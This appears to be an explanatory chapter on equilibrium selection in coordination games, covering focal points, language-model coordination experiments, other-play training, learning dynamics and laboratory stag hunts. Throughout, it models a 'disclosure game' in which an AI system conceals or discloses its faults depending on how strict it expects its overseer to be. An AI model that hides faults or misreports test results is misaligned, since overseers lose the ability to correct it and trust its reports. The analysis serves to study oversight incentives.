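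### Why choose the option that stands out?

An option that stands out, such as heads, is a best response only if the other player is likely to choose it too, and the other player faces the same problem. There are several explanations of how people resolve this circularity.

Cognitive hierarchy theory starts with people who don't think about the other player and pick whatever comes to mind. A slightly more sophisticated player guesses what such a person would pick and picks the same. A player one level up expects this and also picks the same, and so on. When the payoffs are equal, a small bias among the unreflective people is enough to settle the choice. If 52 per cent of them say heads, a player who knows this should always say heads.

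A team reasoner instead looks for a rule that works well if both players follow it, such as "choose the odd one out", even if hardly anyone would pick the odd one out for its own sake.

A simpler theory is that each player expects the other to choose at random and picks the best response. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tested this theory against team reasoning because both might explain much of the existing data. Both lead to High in the Hi-Lo game, for example. The random-choice theory can't explain why people choose Grand Central Station, since every meeting place is equally good if the stranger picks one at random. The disclosure game would separate the two theories, because a player who expects random choices conceals, while a team reasoner discloses.

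In *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), one group (the pickers) answered questions such as "name a year". Another group (the coordinators) answered the same questions but earned money for matching an anonymous partner. Among the pickers, no year got more than 8 per cent of the answers, and many gave their birth year. Among the coordinators, 61 per cent named 1990, the year of the experiment. When asked to name a flower, 35 per cent of pickers and 67 per cent of coordinators said "rose".

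The coordinators who said "rose" may have been following a preference they expected others to have, as cognitive hierarchy theory suggests. That theory explains the choice of 1990 less well, because 1990 was not the most popular year among the pickers. But naming the current year makes sense as a rule for two strangers, who share that year but probably not a year of birth.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, to test cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning. Each had 14 multiple-choice questions and three sets of instructions. Participants either picked an option, guessed what another participant would choose, or tried to coordinate with a partner. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, people who are coordinating should choose roughly what people who are guessing choose, whereas team reasoners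 may choose something else.

The researchers measured agreement with a coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If m_j of n participants chose option j, the index is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1).

Multiplying the chance that two people choose the same option by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 if people choose at random. With five options, it is 5 if everyone agrees. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index in Amsterdam averaged 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating, so people matched more often when they were trying to coordinate. In Nottingham the two averages were closer, at 1.98 and 2.18. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment supported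 cognitive hierarchy theory. People do not seem to have a single method for finding focal points.

### When the players want different equilibria

Focal points can fail when players care even slightly which option they match on. Crawford and colleagues had pairs of players each choose X or Y. When any match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two random players would have matched 64 per cent of the time. When matching on X instead paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and matching on Y paid the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent they would get by tossing coins.

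Most players in this version chose the option that favoured the other player. When the larger prize was $6, most chose the option that favoured them, and players still matched slightly less than half the time.

Crawford and colleagues explain this reversal with a level-k model, which is closely related to cognitive hierarchy theory. Suppose a player expects an unreflective partner to choose the partner's own favourite with probability p, which is slightly above 1/2. If the larger prize is a, going along with the partner's favourite has an expected payoff of 5p, and insisting on one's own has a(1 − p). Insisting is better when

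p < a/(5 + a).

The right-hand side is about 0.505 when a is $5.10 and 0.545 when it is $6. A player who believes p is 0.52 therefore gives way when the difference is ten cents but insists when it is a dollar. Two players who reason this way fail to match in either case. The label on X does not affect the calculation, because the model assumes that even a tiny difference in money attracts an unreflective player more than a label does.

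Schelling had found a stronger effect of labels in a similar question. If both players chose heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of 22 people in the first role and 15 of 22 in the second still chose heads. Their chance of matching was 58 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when the payoffs were equal. A label is therefore a less reliable guide to play when the players disagree about which equilibrium they want.

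### Focal points for language models

Aharon and colleagues gave the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham to more than 20 language models. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. In the basic version, the researchers told each model that its partner was another language model. The main results pool seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

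When picking, the models in this pool agreed with each other more than people did. When guessing and coordinating, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better at both tasks in Nottingham. The models do better when each is compared only with others from its own family. The table shows the average normalised index for people, three of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

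| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People's scores rise by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they try to coordinate instead of just picking. The models' scores rise by at most 0.29. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar default choices, which they would make with or without a partner.

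The design may also inflate the models' scores. If a model always chooses the first of five options, and three orderings each start with a different option, its answers split equally among three options. This gives a normalised index of about 5/3, or 1.67, which is well above chance even though the model's choice doesn't depend on what the options are. Aharon and colleagues report that models often did choose the first option, on the assumption that another language model would do the same. Two models that see the options in different orders can't coordinate this way.

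The researchers found that increasing the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option anyway. Because the equilibria are equally good, there is no correct answer to deduce, and longer reasoning may turn up more reasons for choosing different options. When choosing between 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, for example, people mostly coordinated on 2000, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

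The most effective change was a "culture" prompt. It told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like. With this prompt, the pooled models did as well as people or better in both sets of questions. On a question about times of the week, they almost always chose Saturday night, the most popular choice among people, and their index was 4.74 out of 5. But the prompt also changed the partner from a language model to a human, so it isn't clear whether that or the mention of culture produced the improvement.

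Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were coordinating tended to choose Florida and had an index of 2.88. When advised to choose an option entirely different from the others, the models had nearly the same index, 2.86. But they almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, so a person and a model would usually have failed to match.

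Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed group's index was 0.54 lower than the people-only group's in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the gap fell to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

They also tested a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players see disks on a nine-by-nine board, and each decides which of them should get each disk. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. With five disks there are 2⁵, or 32, pure equilibria, one for each way of dividing the disks. A natural focal point is to give each disk to the nearest player. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that follows this rule. When it played against recorded human choices, the two sides' average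 payoffs added up to about 61, compared with 51 when both sides were human and 66 when the program took the model's place. A visible cue can therefore still help players coordinate when they want different things, at least if it divides the gains fairly evenly.

### Training agents not to rely on labels

Independently trained AI agents may have no shared culture to draw on. They are often trained by self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself. The copies settle on a convention, but another training run may produce a different one, and agents from the two runs then fail to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method to prevent this. During training, states and actions that are interchangeable under the rules are randomly relabeled, separately for each player, so an agent can't benefit from "always choose the third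 lever" if its partner's third lever is a different one.

In a simple example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with its copy. But two strangers who each choose one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. An agent trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that strangers can single out without agreed names for the levers. Each of the nine equilibria that pay 1 is better for both players than the one that other-play selects.

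Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They trained 12 agents with each method. Self-play agents averaged about 24 with the partner they had trained with but 2.5 with self-play agents they had not trained with. Other-play raised the average between agents that had not trained together to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The trial was small, but the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 paired comparisons and tied in two.

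Other-play needs someone to specify which labels are interchangeable. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) removes this requirement by learning the symmetries. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that simply rewarding agents for acting more randomly during training makes independently trained Hanabi agents highly compatible. But in some other games, the amount of randomness needed to make all the agents converge made them play very poorly.

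Removing arbitrary conventions doesn't help players coordinate if nothing else distinguishes the options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with five equivalent cards, from which two agents must choose the same one. Other-play agents matched no more often than chance, even with the partner they had trained with. The researchers then let each agent observe where its partner was directing its attention, and trained the agents to attend to the same card. With this change, independently trained agents matched 82 per cent of the time. They succeeded because each could react to the other before making its final choice, which players in a purely tacit game can't do.

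*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid conventions coordinate well with similar agents but fail with partners who use them. Ignoring labels is sensible when players have no common history, but it wastes information when they do.

### A published rule in the disclosure game

The disclosure game's two pure equilibria have different payoffs, so no relabelling can turn one into the other, and other-play has nothing to remove. History can still affect which one the players reach. Suppose the overseer publishes a rule that it will repair any fault the AI system discloses and keep the system running. The rule isn't binding, so every payoff stays the same. But if it makes each player more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate, they reach the disclosure equilibrium. Both players prefer this equilibrium, so they avoid the conflict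 of interest that undermined labels in Crawford and colleagues' experiment.

A strict rule needs much less credibility than a lenient one to be effective, because the system conceals if it thinks the chance that overseers will be strict is above 1/3. If it expects overseers to follow their published rule 60 per cent of the time, a strict rule leads it to conceal, but a lenient rule does not lead it to disclose, because it still expects a 40 per cent chance of strictness.

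Publishing the rule may not be convincing on its own, because Aumann's argument about promises applies to it too. A record of past cases is better evidence. Suppose the system assumes that the overseer is lenient at some fixed rate and initially considers every rate equally likely. After k lenient cases and no strict ones, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) to leniency in the next case. One lenient case brings this exactly to the threshold of 2/3, and two bring it to 3/4, which is enough for disclosure. If there has also been one strict case, the probability is (k + 1)/(k + 3), and the system needs four lenient cases instead of two.

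The overseer must also know that the system has seen this record. Otherwise the overseer may expect concealment and choose to be strict. Lewis's problem of what counts as the same situation also arises here. If all the past cases were coding errors and the new fault is a misreported test result, the system may treat it as one more fault to disclose while the overseer treats it as dishonesty that the rule was never meant to cover.

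Two organisations could therefore have identical payoff tables, yet an AI system could disclose faults at one and conceal them at the other. To predict what the system will do at each, an analyst needs to know what rules the overseer has published, how it handled earlier cases, and what each player knows about the other's knowledge of those rules and cases. If the system is a language model, its training data and the wording of its instructions also matter, since Aharon and colleagues moved their models from one focal point to another just by changing the prompt.

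## Which equilibrium does learning reach?

A short record of lenient treatment can be enough to make an AI system disclose its faults. Players who learn from such records adjust to what they have seen until their behaviour settles, without having to deduce which equilibrium the others expect. The equilibrium they reach depends on where they start, how they learn and how often they make mistakes.

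### Basins of attraction

The simplest model has one large population whose members meet in random pairs and never make mistakes. They play a symmetric game with the disclosure game's payoffs, in which "cooperating" stands for disclosing or being lenient, and "playing safe" stands for concealing or being strict. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 4x on average and a player who plays safe gets 2 + x.

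Under a learning rule called the replicator dynamics, players copy members of the population who do better. The share using an action grows at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the population's average payoff. For cooperation, this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

The last factor is the payoff advantage of cooperating, which is positive only when x is above 2/3. A population that starts with 70 per cent cooperators therefore ends with everyone cooperating, while one that starts with 65 per cent ends with everyone playing safe.

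An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Here the safe equilibrium's basin contains two-thirds of the starting points, and cooperation's contains the other third. In a symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one always has the larger basin. But a large basin makes an equilibrium likely only if we know nothing about the starting point. If past practice puts x at 0.9, the population will cooperate.

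Another common rule is best response dynamics, in which a small fraction of the population is always switching to the best response to current behaviour. In *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, Golman and Page (2009) note that the two rules have identical basins in symmetric two-by-two games. With only two actions, the better one grows under either rule.

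This agreement can fail when AI systems and overseers form separate populations. Suppose 90 per cent of AI systems disclose but only 45 per cent of overseers are lenient. Disclosure then falls because most overseers are strict, while leniency rises because most AI systems disclose. Under the best response dynamics, only 59 per cent of overseers are lenient by the time disclosure drops to 2/3, so both populations end up playing safe. Under the replicator dynamics, AI systems change more slowly because few of them conceal, so the others have few examples to copy. Leniency reaches 2/3 while 85 per cent of AI systems still disclose, and both populations end up cooperating. Of all combinations of starting shares, one-sixth lead to cooperation under the best response dynamics and about 26 per cent under the replicator dynamics.

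### Two learning rules that almost never agree

With more actions, almost every starting point can lead to different equilibria under the two rules. One of Golman and Page's examples is a stag hunt with two added actions, exploiting naive players and being naive. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row, with the game's one adjustable number set to 100.

| | Safe | Cooperate | Exploit | Naive |
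|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |

Suppose a quarter of the population starts with each action. Exploiting has an average payoff of 2,500, so under the best response dynamics everyone moves towards it, and the shares of the other three actions shrink at the same rate. Exploiting remains the best response until those shares have fallen to 0.08 per cent of their original size and few naive players remain. By then there are also so few cooperators that cooperating has a payoff of only 1.02, compared with 2 for playing safe, so the population moves to the safe equilibrium.

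Under the replicator dynamics, an action only needs an above-average payoff to spread. The exploiters' gains and the naive players' losses cancel out, so the average payoff is 7 at the start. Cooperating has a payoff of 26, so it spreads until everyone cooperates.

As the adjustable number increases, the share of starting points from which the two rules reach the same equilibrium falls towards zero. In another of Golman and Page's examples, the best response dynamics reach the better equilibrium and the replicator dynamics reach the worse one, so neither rule is better in general. The payoffs in these examples are extreme, and in a three-action game that other researchers had used in experiments, the two rules reached different equilibria from only a small share of starting points. But an analyst who predicts behaviour from basins still has to know how the players learn. *Why Learning Doesn't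 Add Up* shows that, in some coordination games, letting players occasionally use a second learning rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

### Rare errors and stochastic stability

If players always follow the learning rule, a population that reaches a strict equilibrium stays there. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) adds a small probability that a player departs from the rule by error. The economist Peyton Young did the same in work published that year. Enough errors at once can move the population from one equilibrium to the other, so its starting point stops mattering in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the error probability approaches zero. If only one state is stochastically stable, the population spends almost all its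 time there when errors are rare.

To find the stable state, we count mistakes. Suppose 12 players each play against all the others, and everyone cooperates. If three players switch to the safe action by mistake, each remaining cooperator faces 8 cooperators among 11 opponents, or 73 per cent. This is above the threshold of 2/3, so the cooperators don't change and the other three return to cooperating. If four players make the mistake, each remaining cooperator faces only 7 cooperators, or 64 per cent, and prefers to play safe. If one of these cooperators switches before any of the four switch back, safe play spreads to everyone.

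Leaving the safe state takes eight errors, because after seven, a player still playing safe faces only 7 cooperators among 11 opponents, too few to make cooperating worthwhile. If each player makes an error with a small probability ε in each period, the chance of exactly four errors is about 495ε⁴ and the chance of exactly eight is about 495ε⁸. As ε shrinks, leaving the safe state becomes far less likely than leaving cooperation, so the safe state is stochastically stable.

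The same comparison holds in any symmetric two-by-two game with a large enough population. More than half the players must make errors to move the population out of the risk-dominant equilibrium, but fewer than half must do so to move it there from the other equilibrium. Stochastic stability therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium without assuming that players reason about each other.

### How long does selection take?

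With an error probability of 1 in 100, four of 12 players err in the same period about once in 220,000 periods, and eight do so about once in 21 trillion. If players act once a day, a cooperative population would take about 600 years to make four simultaneous errors. With 24 players, it takes eight errors to leave cooperation, and the wait rises to about 44 million years. A population that starts out cooperating may therefore continue for longer than any period of practical interest, even though cooperation is not stochastically stable.

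Selection can be much faster if players interact only with their neighbours. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) finds that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, while evolutionary forces may determine it when players meet only a few neighbours. Suppose the 12 players stand in a circle and each plays only with the two beside it. A player with one safe neighbour thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is 1/2, so it plays safe. If two adjacent players play safe by mistake at the same time, each gives the other a reason to continue. Their outer neighbours then switch too, and safe play spreads around the circle.

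Two adjacent players both make errors about once in 830 periods when the circle has 12 players, and about once in 420 when it has 24, because the larger circle has more adjacent pairs. Cooperation can't spread this way, because a cooperator at the edge of a group has a neighbour who plays safe, and so switches back. Play leaves the safe state only if at least every second player makes an error.

*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) found a similar difference when human subjects played a three-player game. People who stayed in fixed groups soon reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with neighbours around a circle eventually reached the risk-dominant one.

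Other changes favour cooperation. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reviews models in which players can also move between locations. Cooperators leave people who play safe instead of adapting to them, and the cooperative locations attract everyone else. But if some players can't move, both equilibria may survive in different places.

Imitation can have the same effect. Suppose each round pairs the 12 players at random, and everyone then copies whoever earned most. When everyone is playing safe, two players who cooperate by mistake and happen to meet get 4 each while everyone else gets 2, so everyone copies them. Cooperation then breaks down only if no two cooperators meet, which takes at least six errors. Imitators end up better off than players who choose best responses, although they know less about the game.

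### Why error rates matter

The counting argument assumes that errors are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that its conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. Errors are often interpreted as experiments, and players in a worse equilibrium might experiment in the hope of finding a better one, while players who already get the highest payoff in the game have little reason to.

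In the 12-player game, suppose the error probability is ε in the safe state and ε^a, where a > 1, when everyone cooperates. Leaving cooperation still takes four errors, but its probability is now proportional to ε^(4a), while the probability of leaving the safe state is proportional to ε⁸. If a > 2, leaving cooperation is rarer than leaving the safe state as ε approaches zero, so cooperation becomes stochastically stable.

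Bergin and Lipman prove, much more generally, that if error rates can vary by state, any long-run outcome of the error-free process can also be the long-run outcome with rare errors. Suitable error rates can therefore select either pure equilibrium of the disclosure game, or divide the population's time between them in any proportion. Adding errors narrows the possibilities only if the analyst can justify restrictions on how often errors occur in each state.

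The selected state changes only if the error rates approach zero at different speeds. Suppose errors are always 1,000 times rarer when everyone cooperates. The probability of leaving cooperation is then proportional to (ε/1,000)⁴, which still exceeds ε⁸ once ε is below 0.001, so the safe state remains stochastically stable. But real error rates don't approach zero. If ε is 0.01, the same population spends about 10,000 times as long cooperating as playing safe. To predict an actual population's behavior, we need to know its error rates as well as which state is stable in the limit.

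The main reply is to derive error rates from the payoffs. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, model players who can make fewer mistakes by taking more care, which requires effort. They take more care when they would lose more from a mistake. In our example, a player who makes a mistake loses 2 in the safe state and only 1 in the cooperative state, so players make fewer mistakes in the safe state, and the original selection still holds. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result depends on players responding to how much they would lose from a mistake, not on care requiring effort.

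This can even strengthen the case for risk dominance. In the logit model, widely used in economics, the probability of an error falls exponentially with the payoff it sacrifices. Leaving cooperation takes four errors, and the sacrifice falls from 1 to 0 as more players make errors, so the total is about 4 × 1/2 = 2. Leaving the safe state takes eight errors, and the sacrifice falls from 2 to 0, so the total is about 8 × 1 = 8. The safe state is twice as hard to leave as cooperation if we count errors, but four times as hard if we weight each error by the payoff it sacrifices.

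The disagreement is therefore about what makes people experiment. If dissatisfaction with a low payoff drives them, they will experiment more in the safe state, where they get 2 instead of 4. If they experiment when the loss from deviating is small, they will do so more in the cooperative state, where that loss is 1 instead of 2. We can't tell from payoffs alone which kind of player we have.

Adding an action that nobody would deliberately choose can also change the prediction. Suppose the added action always pays −1, but cooperating against it pays 100 and playing safe against it pays 0. In the safe state, one player who picks this action by mistake raises the average payoff from cooperating to 100/11, or about 9, compared with about 1.8 for playing safe. One error can now be enough to leave the safe state, while leaving cooperation still takes four errors, so cooperation becomes stochastically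 stable. Weidenholzer notes that in large populations, local interaction makes the prediction more robust to such added actions and to variation in error rates.

### Risk-averse and risk-seeking learners

Learners may also differ in how they respond to uncertain payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study learners who evaluate a random payoff R by

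(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes an average over what the other player might do. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and describes risk-seeking learners, while a negative β gives more weight to low payoffs and describes risk-averse ones. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary expected payoff.

For example, if the other player cooperates half the time, the expected payoff is 2 for cooperating and 2.5 for playing safe. With β = 1, learners value the two options at about 3.3 and 2.6, so they prefer to cooperate. With β = −1, the values are about 0.7 and 2.4, and the preference for playing safe becomes much stronger.

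The table applies their formula for the belief threshold to the disclosure game's payoffs and gives the number of errors needed to leave each equilibrium in a population of 12.

| β | Belief threshold | Errors to leave cooperation | Errors to leave the safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (risk-averse) | 0.96 | 1 | 11 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.67 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 (risk-seeking) | 0.16 | 10 | 2 |

In large populations, the stable equilibrium switches from safe play to cooperation at a β of about 0.28, where the threshold is 1/2. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-by-two coordination games where the two criteria conflict, sufficiently risk-seeking learners select the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse ones select the maximin equilibrium. This result holds both when errors are equally likely and under the logit model.

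A maximin action is the one with the best worst case. Cooperating can give 0 and playing safe gives at least 2, so the safe equilibrium is the maximin one. It is also risk-dominant in this game, but the two can differ, because risk dominance depends on the losses from deviating instead of the worst payoffs. Suppose playing safe against a cooperator gave 1 instead of 3. A player who deviated alone would then lose 3 in the cooperative equilibrium and 2 in the safe one, so cooperation would be risk-dominant. But playing safe would still have the better worst case, 1 instead of 0. In this modified game, neutral learners would select cooperation, while learners with β below about −0.28 would select the safe equilibrium.

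If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, it is stochastically stable whatever the learners' attitude to risk. When the two criteria conflict, a designer who can set β can choose between the equilibria. These are mathematical results about the very long run, so the same questions about waiting times and error rates apply, and the results don't show how quickly trained agents would respond to a change in β.

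### Independent learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn at the same time from the rewards they receive. The simplest kind, independent learners, treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, even though those agents are learning too.

Reinforcement learning is closely related to the population models. Golman and Page treat the replicator dynamics as a form of reinforcement learning, because successful actions spread. *Towards a taxonomy* (2021) studies one model that includes reinforcement learning, the replicator dynamics and best response dynamics as special cases. Results for such simple learners are a useful guide, but they don't automatically apply to large neural networks.

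The disclosure game shows why independent learners can easily end up at a safe but inefficient equilibrium. If both agents start by choosing at random, each sees the other cooperate about half the time. This is below the belief threshold, so both learn to play safe before either has had a reliable partner. After that, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 2, so it learns not to try again.

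Exploration can also undermine cooperation that agents have already learned. Suppose each agent intends to cooperate but chooses at random in a fraction e of rounds, so that it cooperates with probability 1 − e/2. Cooperation remains the best response only if this probability is above 2/3, which requires e to be below 2/3. In Aumann's example, where the threshold is 7/8, e must be below 1/4. Reducing exploration after the agents have learned to play safe does not restore cooperation, because the safe equilibrium is strict.

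An older remedy is to make agents optimistic. In hysteretic learning, an agent adjusts its estimate of an action's reward more when the reward is above the estimate than when it is below. If upward adjustments are four times as large and the partner cooperates half the time, the agent's estimates settle around 3.2 for cooperating and 2.8 for playing safe. The belief threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so two agents that start at random will tend to learn to cooperate. But the agent overestimates risky actions. If its partner's cooperation rate stayed at 40 per cent, it would cooperate and earn 1.6 on average, when it could earn 2.4 by playing safe.

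Risk-seeking agents are optimistic in a similar way. Mohammadi and colleagues cite recent experiments in which such agents were more likely to coordinate on the equilibrium with higher payoffs, and present their theorems as a formal account of this finding.

Another approach, opponent shaping, trains an agent to account for how its actions affect what the other agent learns. Suppose an overseer has seen an AI system conceal ten faults and disclose none. If the overseer initially considered every rate of disclosure equally likely, it needs to see 22 disclosures in a row before it puts the probability of disclosure above 2/3. Each of these disclosures lowers the system's payoff by 2, for a total loss of 44. After that the overseer is lenient, and the system gains 2 per round compared with concealing, so it makes up the loss in another 22 rounds. An independent learner would never accept the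 initial loss for the sake of the later gain, because it treats the overseer's strictness as fixed.

A developer who trains both agents can avoid the problem by searching over pairs of actions and choosing the pair with the highest total payoff, which here is disclosure with leniency. This works only if the developer controls both agents, and they may later interact with partners that someone else trained.

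### Partners from other training runs

An agent can learn to cooperate with its training partner and still fail to cooperate with agents from other training runs. This happened in Hanabi to Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, which had learned different conventions with similar payoffs. In the disclosure game, the equilibria differ in their payoffs as well as their conventions.

Suppose many pairs of AI systems and overseers learn by the replicator dynamics from random starting policies. About 26 per cent of pairs end up cooperating and the rest play safe, which gives an average payoff of about 2.53. If we then pair each AI system with an overseer from another run, both cooperate in only 7 per cent of pairs. In 39 per cent, one cooperates and the other plays safe. The average payoff falls to about 1.95, slightly less than if everyone always played safe.

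The AI systems that learned to disclose lose the most from this change, with their average payoff falling from 4 to about 1.06. If they keep learning with these overseers, they will start to conceal. A developer who had tested them only with the overseers they trained with would have correctly concluded that they had an incentive to disclose, but they have no such incentive with the typical overseer they now face.

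Training with a variety of partners makes an agent less dependent on any one of them, but the mix of partners then determines which equilibrium it learns. An AI system learns to disclose if more than two-thirds of the overseers in training are lenient, and to conceal if fewer are. If 80 per cent are lenient in training but only half are lenient after release, a system that has stopped learning will keep disclosing even though concealing would now have a higher payoff.

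Training may also leave part of an agent's strategy undetermined. In the version of the disclosure game where the AI system sees the overseer's policy before it chooses, training only with lenient overseers never rewards or penalises what the system would do under a strict one. A single test with a strict overseer could reveal that behaviour, but more tests with lenient overseers would not.

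## Which equilibria do people and language models play?

For decades, economists have paid volunteers to play coordination games, and researchers now give similar games to language models. People tend to abandon the best equilibrium when it requires a lot of confidence in others, although no rule predicts their choices exactly. Language models' choices depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on whether the models can send each other messages.

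### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people play a minimum-effort game ten times. Each person privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever of the seven it is. A player who alone chooses one number higher pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, while a player who alone chooses one number lower saves 10 cents but loses 20.

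In the first round, 33 of the 107 people chose 7 and only 2 chose 1. By the tenth round, 77 chose 1. But when people played the same game in fixed pairs, most pairs ended up choosing 7.

The belief threshold can explain this difference, but payoff dominance can't, because it selects 7 whatever the size of the group. If a player considers only 7 and 1, choosing 1 pays $0.70 for certain, while choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same and $0.10 if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore better if the chance that all the others choose it is above 1/2. In a pair, the one other player must choose 7 with a probability of more than 1/2. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must choose 7 with a probability of more than (1/2)^(1/14), or about 0.95. Only 31 per cent of people chose 7 in the first round.

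The experimenters also removed the charge for choosing a high number. Nearly everyone eventually chose 7, but the groups fell back to low numbers after the charge returned, so having recently reached the better equilibrium was not enough to keep them there.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, and notes that traditional refinements of equilibrium don't explain it. Trembling-hand perfection, for example, keeps all seven equilibria because they are all strict. Goeree and Holt (2005) also found that people in small groups chose lower efforts when the cost of effort was high, even though raising that cost within limits leaves the set of equilibria unchanged.

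### Two-player stag hunts

If players lost twice as much from each kind of mistake in the disclosure game, the belief threshold would stay at 2/3, but they would have a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) tested whether a stronger incentive changes how people play by comparing three games with a threshold of 4/5. In each game, a player got 45 if both cooperated and 0 for cooperating alone. Groups of eight people played one of the games for 75 rounds, with a random partner each round.

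| Safe action's payoff if partner cooperates | Safe action's payoff if partner plays safe | Advantage of playing safe when 60% cooperate | Share cooperating in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 44% |

In all three games, most people cooperated at the start, but fewer than the 80 per cent needed to make cooperating worthwhile. They gave up cooperating most completely in the game where they lost the most by it. Risk dominance selects the safe equilibrium in all three games, so it predicts the direction of change but not the large differences between the games.

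The games also differ in how risky the safe action is. In the first row of the table it pays 35 or 40, but in the last row it pays anything from 12 to 42, which is nearly as variable as cooperating. Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012) separated the effect of the actions' relative riskiness from the effect of how much a player loses by making a mistake. They found that relative riskiness strongly affected how often people cooperated. When it stayed the same, the size of the loss had no effect on how often people cooperated, though a larger loss made them respond more to earlier rounds.

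*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combined data from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People cooperated more when cooperation was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to cooperate. The size of cooperation's basin of attraction was more informative. Larger basins produced more cooperation, even after the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to risk. In these games the basin is the range of beliefs above the threshold, so its size is 1/3 in the disclosure game and 1/5 in the three games above.

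Risk dominance depends only on whether that range is larger than 1/2. A game with a threshold of 0.51 falls in the same class as one with a threshold of 0.95, and in a different class from one with a threshold of 0.49, so it isn't surprising that people respond more gradually.

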